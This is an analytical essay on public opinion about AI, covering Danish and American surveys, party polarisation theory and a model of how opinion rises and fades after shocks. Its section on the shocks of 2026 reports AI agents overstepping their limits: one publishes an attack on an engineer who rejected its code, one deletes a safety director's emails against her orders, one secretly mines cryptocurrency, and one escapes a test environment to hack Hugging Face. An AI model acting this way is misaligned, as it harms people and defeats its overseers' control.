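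In Denmark, researchers asked a panel of 5,899 people in spring 2022 and again in 2024 whether the benefits of AI in health care outweighed the risks. The share who saw more benefit than risk fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw more risk doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%.

The researchers also compared the 20% who had tried ChatGPT with the rest. Among people who were unsure in 2022, 29% of later users came to see more benefit than risk, compared with 14% of non-users. Among people who already had a firm view, use had no detectable effect in either direction, except that users were less likely to become unsure. But users chose to try ChatGPT, and 62% of them had seen more benefit than risk in medical AI before ChatGPT existed, compared with 35% of the others. In the unweighted analysis, unsure people who used ChatGPT were also more likely to decide that the risks were greater. The safest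 reading is that trying the product helps undecided people make up their minds, more often in its favour.

### Comparing countries

Attitudes toward AI became more negative in Switzerland, Denmark, Britain and the United States after 2022, but the size of the change depends too much on the question asked to rank the countries by it. American concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. Over nearly the same months, from January to October 2023, the Dutch panel showed no clear turn against ChatGPT. The Dutch question was about one product, however, and people can like a chatbot while worrying about AI in general.

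Americans and Danes can be compared more closely on health care. In March 2026, 45% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in health care, and 43% said the opposite. In the 2024 Danish survey, people who saw more benefit outnumbered those who saw more risk by about five to one. Part of that gap must come from differences between the surveys. The Danish participants had volunteered for further research, their average age was over 60, and about half had diabetes. They could also answer that benefits and risks were equal or that they did not know. The two years between the surveys also matter. Still, the gap is wide enough that Danes were probably more favourable to medical AI than Americans.

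Americans are more negative about other uses of AI. In the same poll, 64% expected it to do more harm than good in education. As with genetic engineering, people seem more willing to accept a technology when it treats disease, so public opinion in a country can look favorable to AI only because pollsters asked about medicine.

### Rising use, rising concern

American use of AI grew during the same months in which opinion got worse. Quinnipiac University asked about both in April 2025 and March 2026:

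| United States | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
| Have used AI to create images | 16% | 24% |
| Say they have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Expect more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |

People who avoid AI cannot account for all of the rise in perceived harm, because their share shrank to barely a quarter of adults in 2026. Trust also stayed low, with only 21% in March 2026 thinking they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier. In February, an Economist poll by YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI, 23% used it regularly, and 58% had little or no trust in it.

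People who said they knew more about AI were more likely to be very concerned about it, and also more likely to be very excited. Among people who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned and 12% were very excited. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, the figures were 31% and 3%. People rated their own knowledge, and worried people may read more about AI, so these figures do not show that learning about AI causes worry.

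Young adults are the hardest group to reconcile with the idea that familiarity reassures people, because they say they know the most about AI and their concern has grown fastest. McClain and Park note that most adults under 30 use chatbots but are as likely to say the tools hurt their creativity as help it. Slovic's account is still consistent with this, since it predicts reassurance only when people feel in control, and someone who expects AI to take entry-level jobs probably does not. The pattern also exists outside the United States. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI weekly despite worries about privacy and trust.

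### The shocks of 2026

Most of the 2026 shocks involved AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own:

- **By March.** Fortune (2026) described three incidents in three weeks. One agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta while she ordered it to stop. A third secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.
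- **June.** President Donald Trump signed an order creating a framework for the government to vet the security risks of the most advanced models, as DLN News (2026) reported.
- **July.** An OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Stepback's *Rogue AI aren’t science fiction anymore*.
- **Early September.** Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, covers its response). Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, then resigned in public. Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", in a post that had more than 70 million views when TPT, an American public television station, covered it.
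- **16 September.** OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, as reported by Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. They were its first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.
- **16 October.** The company disclosed another four, involving financial, medical and government data. It classed two incidents as "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

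Press attention to the dangers of AI grew over the summer. *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a column in The Star, recalls a meeting in May with Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Soares was baffled that so few journalists were writing about the danger. The columnist didn't write about it then either, because job losses and data centres seemed more pressing, but did so in August, after the Hugging Face attack. By 1 September, Kahn was urging all companies to rethink how they secured their agents (*OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

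### Opinion had worsened before the summer

The table matches these events to questions that pollsters asked in the same words at least twice. The dates show when the interviews took place, except for September, which is when Quinnipiac published its results.

| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 |
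| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | +14 |
| Concerned AI may make own job obsolete, workers (Quinnipiac University) | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) | +9 |
| More harm than good overall (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) | +8 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Gallup) | 73% (2025) | 79% (May 2026) | +6 |
| More concerned than excited (McClain and Park) | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | +2 |
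| Negative impact on the country (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) | −3 |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |

All the large increases came before the Hugging Face attack. Gradually growing worry about work fits them better than the agent incidents that Fortune described, even though those incidents coincided with Quinnipiac's interviews of 19 to 23 March. The increases were measured over eleven months, and expectations about jobs moved most, which neither a deleted inbox nor a hostile article about an engineer would explain. Growing worry about work also fits the 7-point rise in workers' fear of losing their jobs to technology that Saad reported in mid-September. Most of that rise had probably happened by spring.

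Only the last row of the table spans the events from July to September, and it shows no rise. If Quinnipiac's September sample was about as large as its March one, the margin of error on the change is about 4.7 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. A rise as large as the 14 points Pew recorded between 2022 and 2023 would almost certainly have been visible. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm also barely changed, from 62% in March to 61% in September.

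The warnings may still have had an effect. Opinion could have improved between March and August and then worsened again. The question is also about daily life, and someone who reads that an agent has hacked a company may become more afraid for humanity without expecting more harm in their own life. A question about catastrophic risk would have been a better test if pollsters had also asked it before July.

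### The September warnings

Pollsters asked many such questions in September, mostly too late to provide a baseline. Quinnipiac University found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Its March release had no comparable question. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In March, 51% had told Quinnipiac that AI was moving faster than they expected. The two figures don't show a rise, because people can expect fast progress and still think it too fast.

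CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about other people's use of the models. They wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac also found that more people were concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous agents (33%). Misuse by people was still the bigger fear even after a summer of news about agents.

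CBS News (2026) asked about jobs before the summer, in a poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May. 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 18% expected it to increase them and 17% expected no effect. A later poll with the same wording could test whether fears about control have spread to work.

Two YouGov reports describe rising worry. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers interviews from 18 to 21 September. Its figures for each party imply that roughly four in ten adults called the risks of AI very serious, though the share differed considerably between parties. In Britain, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of prominent warnings.

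These reports can be reconciled with Quinnipiac's flat result. A question about how serious AI's risks are is closer to the subject of the warnings than a question about harm in daily life. Members of YouGov's volunteer panel may also follow the news more closely than people who answer a random telephone call. But the rise in concern in September can't be attributed to the warnings unless an earlier reading was taken just before them. Some of the rise could be part of the worsening of opinion that Quinnipiac and Gallup had already recorded by May.

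The warnings also did not make AI a leading political issue. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that in late October, voters' top priorities for the midterm elections were the economy, health care and the Iran war. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. The 70 million views of Coxon's post are therefore a poor guide to how much the event mattered to voters. Those views include repeat visits and readers abroad, and reading a warning takes far less commitment than ranking AI above the cost of living.

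There is no good evidence yet on whether any September rise lasted into November. Roser published his comparison of American surveys on 16 November, but its latest reading is from October. Settling the question would require a November poll that repeated a September question, with the same pollster and method. Even then, a steady figure could mean either that the September effect lasted or that it faded while OpenAI's October disclosures caused new alarm.

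## Judging whether opinion will divide by party

Pew's national figure for concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, but the party that was more concerned then is now the less concerned one. An accurate forecast of the national figure would still have missed that reversal. Before forecasting the parties separately, a forecaster has to define what counts as "dividing."

### Three meanings of polarisation

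People use the word "polarisation" for at least three different changes, and each needs its own measure.

- **A wider party gap.** Below, this is the Democratic share minus the Republican share, so a negative gap means that more Republicans gave the answer.
- **More extreme answers.** Add up the shares who choose the two ends of the scale, such as "very worried" and "not at all worried".
- **Alignment with the party.** Question the same people twice. Among those who supported the same party both times, take the share who moved to their party's position and subtract the share who moved away from it. This takes a panel, and parties with recognisable positions.

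The three can differ. In this invented example, two parties have 100 supporters each. Party A's leaders warn about AI, and party B's leaders dismiss the warnings.

| | Very worried | Somewhat worried | Not very worried | Not at all worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party, before | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Party A, after | 5 | 55 | 35 | 5 |
| Party B, after | 5 | 35 | 55 | 5 |

Between the surveys, 10 worried supporters of party B joined party A, and 10 unworried supporters of party A joined party B. This widened the party gap from 0 to 20 points, even as extreme answers fell from 20% to 10%. Nobody switched between worried and unworried, including those who stayed with their party, so alignment was zero.

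Most polls allow only the first measure, so they can't show whether people adopted their party's views or switched to a party that already shared their own.

### Taking cues from party leaders

The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of how parties shape opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Most people have no fixed opinion on most issues. They carry a mixture of considerations picked up from public debate, and they answer a survey question from whichever come to mind first. A message adds to the mixture only if a person hears it and then accepts it:

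probability of being influenced = probability of hearing the message × probability of accepting it once heard

People who follow politics hear more messages, but they are also better at recognising and rejecting those from the other side. Suppose party B's leaders start saying that fears about AI are exaggerated (the numbers are again invented):

| | Hear the message | Accept it if heard | Influenced |
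|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive supporters of party B | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Attentive supporters of party A | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Inattentive supporters of party B | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Inattentive supporters of party A | 20% | 40% | 8% |

The message moves the two parties' attentive supporters 40 points apart, but the inattentive ones only 4. If both parties' leaders had sent the same message, attentive people in both parties would have moved together. In Zaller's main example, the Vietnam War, support was highest among attentive people of all leanings while leaders of both parties backed the war. Once leaders divided, attentive doves turned against it and attentive hawks did not.

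Researchers disagree about how strongly people follow such cues. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) found that when people learned that the parties were far apart on an issue, party endorsements influenced them more and the substance of the arguments less. But *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) found that cues in real news reports barely changed most people's policy views, although earlier experiments with artificial materials had commonly found strong effects. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) notes that the influence of cues varies dramatically between contexts. A forecaster should therefore expect leaders to move their supporters slowly, through repetition, and should not infer a large shift from a single speech.

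### Cultural cognition and the nanotechnology experiment

A rival explanation, the cultural cognition thesis associated with the legal scholar Dan Kahan, does not depend on leaders. It holds that people accept or dismiss evidence of a danger depending on whether it suits their group's idea of a good society. People who value markets and established authority tend to doubt risks that would justify restricting business, while those who value equality and collective responsibility tend to take these risks seriously.

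Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). Nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small particles, was a good test because about four in five participants had heard little or nothing about it. The researchers measured the values of roughly 1,850 Americans and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups read a brief definition of nanotechnology, and one also read two balanced paragraphs about its possible benefits and risks.

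Among people given only the definition, about 61% at both ends of the value scales thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. Among those who read the balanced paragraphs, an estimated 86% of people who favoured markets and authority thought so, compared with 23% of people who favoured equality and community. The same information opened a gap of about 63 points. If AI worked this way, a salience shock could divide the public simply by making people read about the subject.

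The psychologist Sander van der Linden later objected that the questions about values overlap with political attitudes, so using them to explain political disagreement is partly circular. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath pointed out that people with no wish to side with their group can still draw different conclusions from the same text, because they trust different sources or started with different beliefs. Alexander Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) reported many experiments in which information moved opposing groups in the same direction by similar amounts. Nanotechnology never became a partisan issue in the United States, so a gap that appears within minutes in an experiment may never appear in national politics.

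The early AI polls also fit the thesis poorly. Republicans are on average friendlier to markets, so they should have been less worried than Democrats from the start, but they were more worried.

### The American party gap since 2021

The table gives the share of each party's supporters who were more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's surveys. The figures up to 2025 come mainly from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), and those for 2026 come from Roser. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

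| Survey | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 45% | 31% | about −14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| June 2026 | 49% | 56% | +7 |

Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* rounds the gap between the parties in the first two surveys to about 15 points and describes the 2025 result as a consensus. The gap did close and then partly reopen, but with the other party ahead. The difference between the parties therefore moved in one direction, by 20 points between 2023 and 2026, and the 2025 consensus looks more like the point at which one party overtook the other.

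From 2023 to 2025, Republican concern fell by 9 points and Democratic concern rose by 5. Over the following year, most of the change came from Democrats, whose concern rose by another 5 points while Republican concern fell by only 1. That last year is the least certain part of the series. The 2025 survey had 5,023 respondents and the 2026 survey had 3,488, so the margin of error on the change in the gap is about 4.4 points before weighting and perhaps 5.4 after it. The 6-point change only just exceeds the weighted margin.

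Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 is the most obvious explanation for the crossing, since neither party's values reversed in three years. Republicans may have adopted his favourable view of the AI industry, as Zaller would expect, while Democrats reacted against it. Or people may feel calmer about the country's direction when their own party is in charge, as they do when Gallup asks them to rate industries.

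Answers to questions about regulators support the second explanation. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans between 2024 and February 2026, and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. This share was 16 points higher among Republicans in 2024 and 13 points higher among Democrats in 2026, a swing of 29 points. The people running the government had changed, so supporters of both parties could revise their answers without rethinking AI. But distrust of American companies to use AI responsibly also fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats, although there had been no similar change in who ran the companies. The Washington Times (2026) describes a similar split in the Axios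 Harris poll, in which supporters of the two parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024 and very differently two years later.

The partisan gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president if it depends on who holds the office, but persist if it is based on the parties' positions.

### Why other questions give wider or narrower gaps

Measures other than concern about AI in daily life also show party gaps. In September 2026, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, a 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. In an AP-NORC poll the same month, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

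The parties differ much less on questions about remedies. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that slightly more Republicans than Democrats favoured regulating AI. In a 2025 University of Maryland survey, almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons after reading arguments from both sides.

| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap | Source |
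|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour regulating AI | 61% | 56% | −5 | Axios |
| Favour a treaty against autonomous weapons | 75% | 77% | +2 | University of Maryland |
| More concerned than excited | 49% | 56% | +7 | Roser |
| Little or no confidence in US companies | 53% | 65% | +12 | Pew Research Center |
| Risks of AI are very serious | 29% | 53% | +24 | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | about 50% | about 75% | about +25 | Fortune |

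The level of worry at which each question divides the public explains very little of the difference between Pew's 7-point party gap and YouGov's 24-point gap. If worry follows a bell curve in each party, the gap is widest when the cut-off is near the middle, and both questions divide the public fairly near the middle. Converted to standard deviations, the parties are still 0.18 apart on Pew's question, 0.63 on YouGov's and about 0.67 on AP-NORC's.

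How pollsters count independents explains somewhat more. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party with that party, while YouGov's figures keep independents separate. If leaners made up a third of each side, and 50% of Democratic leaners and 40% of Republican leaners called the risks very serious, counting them with the parties would reduce YouGov's gap from 24 points to about 19, still far above 7.

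The rest probably comes from the subject and the date. Pew did its interviews in June. By late September, some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and Trump was arguing against one because of competition with China. People are much more likely to take sides in that argument when answering a question about speed or serious risk than when answering one about daily life. No pollster has published results for all these questions from the same month, so we don't know how much each explanation contributes.

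### Mixed signals from politicians

Zaller's account requires people to know where their party stands, and in 2026 Republicans were hearing contradictory messages. In 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to reject a moratorium on state AI laws. Trump later issued an order that gave the industry one of its main priorities, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*. Tech Brew also mentions a growing conflict between the party's populists and its Silicon Valley allies.

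Republican voters had largely not followed the president. In a 2025 survey of 763 people who had voted in 2024, 55% opposed the moratorium, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin*. Among Trump voters, opposition exceeded support by more than 20 points. The institute is a conservative group that has criticised the industry's agenda, but POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) also found that Trump voters, though more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris voters, were sceptical of letting the industry develop without government safeguards.

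The midterm campaign brought AI to more voters' attention without clearly tying the issue to either party. AI and data centres were a major issue in 40% of races, according to Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism*. Yet few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Most supporters of both parties wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control, but Republicans were more concerned about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats about the environment.

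### Experiments on AI and party cues

The direct test would be to show randomly assigned groups the same AI policy with a Democratic endorsement, a Republican endorsement or no endorsement. The closest experiments published in 2025 and 2026 test something slightly different.

The largest study, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either no statement or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from a fictitious politician. The statements carried no party label. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

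The statements also brought people's opinions closer together. The pessimistic one had more effect on people who had started out positive about the technology, and the optimistic one on people who had started out negative. This is nearly the opposite of the nanotechnology result, although Battiston and colleagues grouped people by their existing beliefs about technology instead of their values. People who start near one end of a scale also have more room to move towards the other. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, which Battiston and colleagues think helps to explain why parties had not campaigned on AI. The experiment left out party labels, so it is little guide to what happens once parties do campaign.

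Two other studies test political cues, but neither shows how a party label affects opinion on AI policy. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot was less able to talk people out of misconceptions when they had been told it was biased against their party. People can evidently see an AI product as belonging to the other side, but the experiment did not cover AI policy. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* compared statements by Pope Leo XIV, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the technology investor Marc Andreessen, and voters agreed less with Andreessen's. The statements differed in content as well as speaker, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a name.

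### Will AI divide Americans as climate change did?

Agreement between the parties in early polls does not guarantee that they will continue to agree. Climate change is the main precedent for a technical issue that became partisan. In Gallup's 1997 survey, about half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. Partisan differences over vaccines grew substantially later, during the 2010s, for reasons that *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) describes as still contested.

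Some of the same conditions exist for AI, since a wealthy industry wants to avoid regulation and one party's president has taken its side. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied state laws on AI from 2019 to 2022 and surveyed 129 state legislators. They found that cooperation between the parties depended on problems being vaguely defined and remedies being mild. Both parties could support requirements to disclose the use of AI, Republicans because the burden was light and Democrats because they hoped for stricter rules later. Jacobson and colleagues call this "pseudo-consensus". Bills became partisan when supporters presented them as a matter of racial or social equity, or proposed stronger regulation. The 61% and 56% who favour "regulating AI" in the Vanderbilt poll may likewise disagree about how strict the rules should be.

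Politicians could also appeal to people's beliefs about who gains and loses from AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey that sorted about 6,000 Americans and Canadians into four groups by these beliefs. People who expected AI to replace workers preferred policies to prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These differences already matched party preferences to some extent.

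The main evidence that concern is shared across parties is that about half of Republicans have remained concerned since June 2025, even though Trump has continued to favour the industry. If they were strongly influenced by his position, their concern should have fallen further. Job losses would also affect both parties' supporters within years, whereas the harms of climate change seemed remote to many Americans in the 1990s. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists.

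A split as wide as the one over climate change looks unlikely within a year or two, because Republican politicians would first have to agree with one another. Republicans and Democrats are more likely to differ moderately on general concern, widely on speed and the president's policies, and slightly on human control. For Pew's question in mid-2027, the gap would be +7 if nothing changes and about +14 if the trend since 2023 continues. Part of that trend probably came from a change of president, which will not happen again before then, so about +10 is a reasonable central estimate.

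### Signs to watch

- **Attentive voters.** If leaders are dividing the public, the gap should open first among people who follow politics closely. A fall in concern among attentive Republicans alone would be an early warning, even if the party's overall figure had not moved.
- **Votes in Congress.** The 99–1 vote sent no party signal. A series of party-line votes on AI would send a clear one.
- **Undecided Republicans.** More than a quarter of voters had no opinion on the moratorium in 2025. If undecided Republicans start to favour overriding state laws while Democrats do not, they are probably learning their party's position.
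- **Specific remedies.** Disagreement should appear on licensing, liability or taxes before it appears on "regulation" in general.
- **Which party people trust on AI.** A clear lead for either party would suggest that voters have begun to see the issue as belonging to one side.
- **The same people over time.** A panel could show whether Republicans are becoming less worried or worried people are leaving the party.
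- **A change of president.** If the gap reverses when the White House changes hands, it mainly measured confidence in whoever was governing.

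## Fitting a model of rise and decay

The estimate of a 10-point party gap in mid-2027 was a judgement between two forecasts, one of no change and one that continued the linear trend. After a shock, opinion often jumps and then partly reverts, which neither forecast describes. One equation can describe this pattern and most of the other trajectories.

### Building the equation

Let y(t) be the percentage of people who are concerned at time t, counted in months. Before any event:

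y(t) = b + g·t

Here b is the starting level (the percentage at t = 0) and g is the trend in points per month. An event at time t₀ then adds a jump of A points. If the whole jump lasted, the equation from then on would be b + g·t + A. Usually some of it fades, so the next step is to split the jump into a lasting part, r, and a temporary part, 1 − r, which halves every H months:

y(t) = b + g·t + A·[r + (1 − r)·2^(−(t − t₀)/H)]

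At the moment of the event, the power of 2 equals 1, so the bracket equals 1 and concern rises by the full A points. As time passes, the power of 2 shrinks towards 0, so the bracket moves towards r.

Suppose concern is steady at 40%, an event adds 12 points, a quarter of the jump lasts, and the rest decays with a half-life of six months. The lasting part is 3 points and the temporary part is 9. After six months, 4.5 of the 9 points remain, so concern is 47.5%. After a year it is about 45%, and it eventually settles at 43%. Because the half-life applies only to the temporary part, the jump as a whole takes about nine and a half months to halve.

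Psychology gives some reason to expect two parts. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways of forming an opinion. Some people judge a message when they hear it and remember their judgment, sometimes even after they forget the message. Most people answer survey questions from whatever comes to mind, as in Zaller's account, so the effect disappears as they forget the message. A message that reaches both groups should therefore produce a large short-lived change in opinion and a small lasting one.

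### Which values give which trajectory

The table uses a starting level of 40% and no trend. Its values reproduce the invented trajectories from the beginning to within a point.

| Trajectory | Jump A | Lasting part r | Half-life H | After 1 month | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 0 | Any | Any | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Fading | 13 | 0 | 9 months | 52% | 45% | 41% |
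| Step | 12 | 1 | Any | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Continued growth | 5 | 5.2 | 21 months | 46% | 52% | 60% |

When concern keeps growing after the event, r is greater than 1, so the event's eventual effect (5 × 5.2 = 26 points) is larger than its first effect. A positive trend g would also make concern keep rising, but that rise would have begun before the event. Distinguishing the two requires surveys from before the event.

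When an event divides the parties, each one needs its own equation. With a half-life of 10 months, the earlier example fits if party A's concern jumps by about 9 points and settles 21 points above its old level, while party B's jumps by about 2 points and settles 9 points below, so r is negative for party B.

Some real series don't fit any value of r between 0 and 1, because the decline is then always fastest right after the event. Japanese anxiety about contaminated food, for example, held steady for three years after Fukushima before it fell.

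### Estimating the values

A forecaster can fit the equation in a spreadsheet. For any fixed half-life, the equation is an ordinary regression with four unknowns: b, g, the lasting points (A × r) and the temporary points (A × (1 − r)). The forecaster runs the regression for a range of half-lives and keeps the half-life that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. Adding the lasting and temporary points gives A, and dividing the lasting points by A gives r.

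With a known event date, the equation has five unknowns. Estimating them requires at least two surveys before the event, for b and g, and three after it, for A, r and H. The equation would fit five surveys perfectly even if it were wrong, so testing it requires more than five.

The Pew Research Center's series on AI is too short for fitting a model of rise and decay, since it has no reliable trend from before the 2023 rise. The later readings show no visible fading from which to estimate a half-life, and the 2026 reading alone had a margin of error of 1.8 points.

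### Calculating the retained share

A short series can still give a retained share, which needs only three readings:

retained share = (later − before) ÷ (just after − before)

If there is no trend and the second survey comes immediately after the event, this equals the bracketed term in the equation. The table applies it to the European Commission's figures on support for GM food and Pew's figures on concern about AI.

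| Series | Before | Just after | Later | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, support for GM food | 52% (1996) | 37% (1999) | 46% (2002) | −6 ÷ −15 = 0.40 |
| | | | 44% (2010) | −8 ÷ −15 = 0.53 |
| Greece, support for GM food | 49% (1996) | 21% (1999) | 26% (2002) | −23 ÷ −28 = 0.82 |
| | | | 10% (2010) | −39 ÷ −28 = 1.39 |
| US, concern about AI | 38% (2022) | 52% (2023) | 50% (2025) | 12 ÷ 14 = 0.86 |
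| | | | 52% (2026) | 14 ÷ 14 = 1.00 |

The retained share in Britain was 0.40, then 1.13 in 2005, when support was 35%, and then 0.53, so the series does not show a partial recovery that held. One shock with one half-life cannot produce this sequence. Either new events moved British opinion or the change of survey wording after 2002 distorted the series.

A value above 1, like the Greek 1.39, means opinion kept moving in the same direction after the "just after" survey. The first shock's effect may have grown, later shocks may have added to it, or opinion may have been moving that way before the event.

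Even a slight underlying trend changes the estimate of how much of an event's effect lasts. If American concern about AI would have kept rising by a point a year without any event, as it did between Pew's first two surveys, it would have reached about 38.6% by August 2023 and 41.5% by June 2026. The event's effect would then have shrunk from 13.4 points to 10.5, a retained share of 0.78 instead of the 1.00 estimated with no trend. Sampling error is too large to tell whether the one-point trend was real.

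Experimenters can remove such drift with a control group. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could shift people's moral judgments. An index of movement in the intended direction was 0.087 straight afterwards and 0.158 two weeks later. Without the control group, the retained share would be 1.82. But the index also rose among people who had talked to a neutral chatbot, from −0.020 to 0.030. Subtracting their scores leaves effects of 0.107 and 0.128, and a retained share of 1.20. With about 50 participants, the remaining growth could easily be chance.

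A value near 1 can also be very uncertain. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) uses the same measure, which it calls a "retention ratio", and reports a value of 1.02 after 14 days among 400 people. The 95% range for the change between the two measurements is consistent with a ratio anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5, so half of the effect could have faded.

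### Choosing the "just after" survey

Using the highest poll as the peak exaggerates how much opinion fades afterward. Suppose concern rises from 40% to 52% and stays there. Because of sampling error, the highest of four polls of 1,000 people will average about 53.6%. Measured from that peak, a later reading of 52% gives a retained share of 12 ÷ 13.6, or 0.88, although nothing has faded. The distortion is worse when the change is smaller or there are more polls. If the true rise is 4 points and the forecaster takes the highest of ten polls, the retained share will look like about 0.62. The forecaster can avoid this by deciding, before seeing the results, to use the first poll after the event or a fixed date as the peak.

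A late first poll has the reverse effect, because some of the jump may have faded before anyone measured it. Suppose an event in March 2023 raised American concern about AI from 38% to 58%, and 6 of those 20 points then faded with a half-life of one month. By Pew's survey in early August, concern would have fallen to about 52% and stayed there. The true retained share would be 0.70, but the share calculated from the surveys would be 1.00. There is no particular evidence for such a spike, but Pew's data can't rule it out.

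### Repeated shocks

Advanced AI keeps producing new events, and each can have its own jump, lasting part and half-life. If their effects simply add up, the equation becomes:

y(t) = b + g·t + the sum, over every event so far, of Aᵢ·[rᵢ + (1 − rᵢ)·2^(−(t − tᵢ)/Hᵢ)]

*Applying Computational Engineering Modelling to Analyse the Social Impact of Conflict* (2025) models violent events in a similar way. In its example, an event's influence shrinks by about 0.3% a day, which gives a half-life of 231 days. The model drops the event when 1% of its influence is left, after about 4.2 years. This amounts to setting r to zero for every event. The decay rates are assumptions, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show how fast real effects fade.

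When shocks repeat, a plateau has two possible explanations. In the invented example below, concern starts at 40%. Under the first explanation, one shock permanently adds 12 points. Under the second, each shock's effect halves every year, but a new 6-point shock arrives just before each annual poll until year 3.

| Poll | One lasting shock | Points left from earlier shocks | New shock | Total with fading shocks |
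|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 52% | 0 | 12 | 52% |
| Year 1 | 52% | 6 | 6 | 52% |
| Year 2 | 52% | 6 | 6 | 52% |
| Year 3 | 52% | 6 | 6 | 52% |
| Year 4 | 52% | 6 | 0 | 46% |
| Year 5 | 52% | 3 | 0 | 43% |

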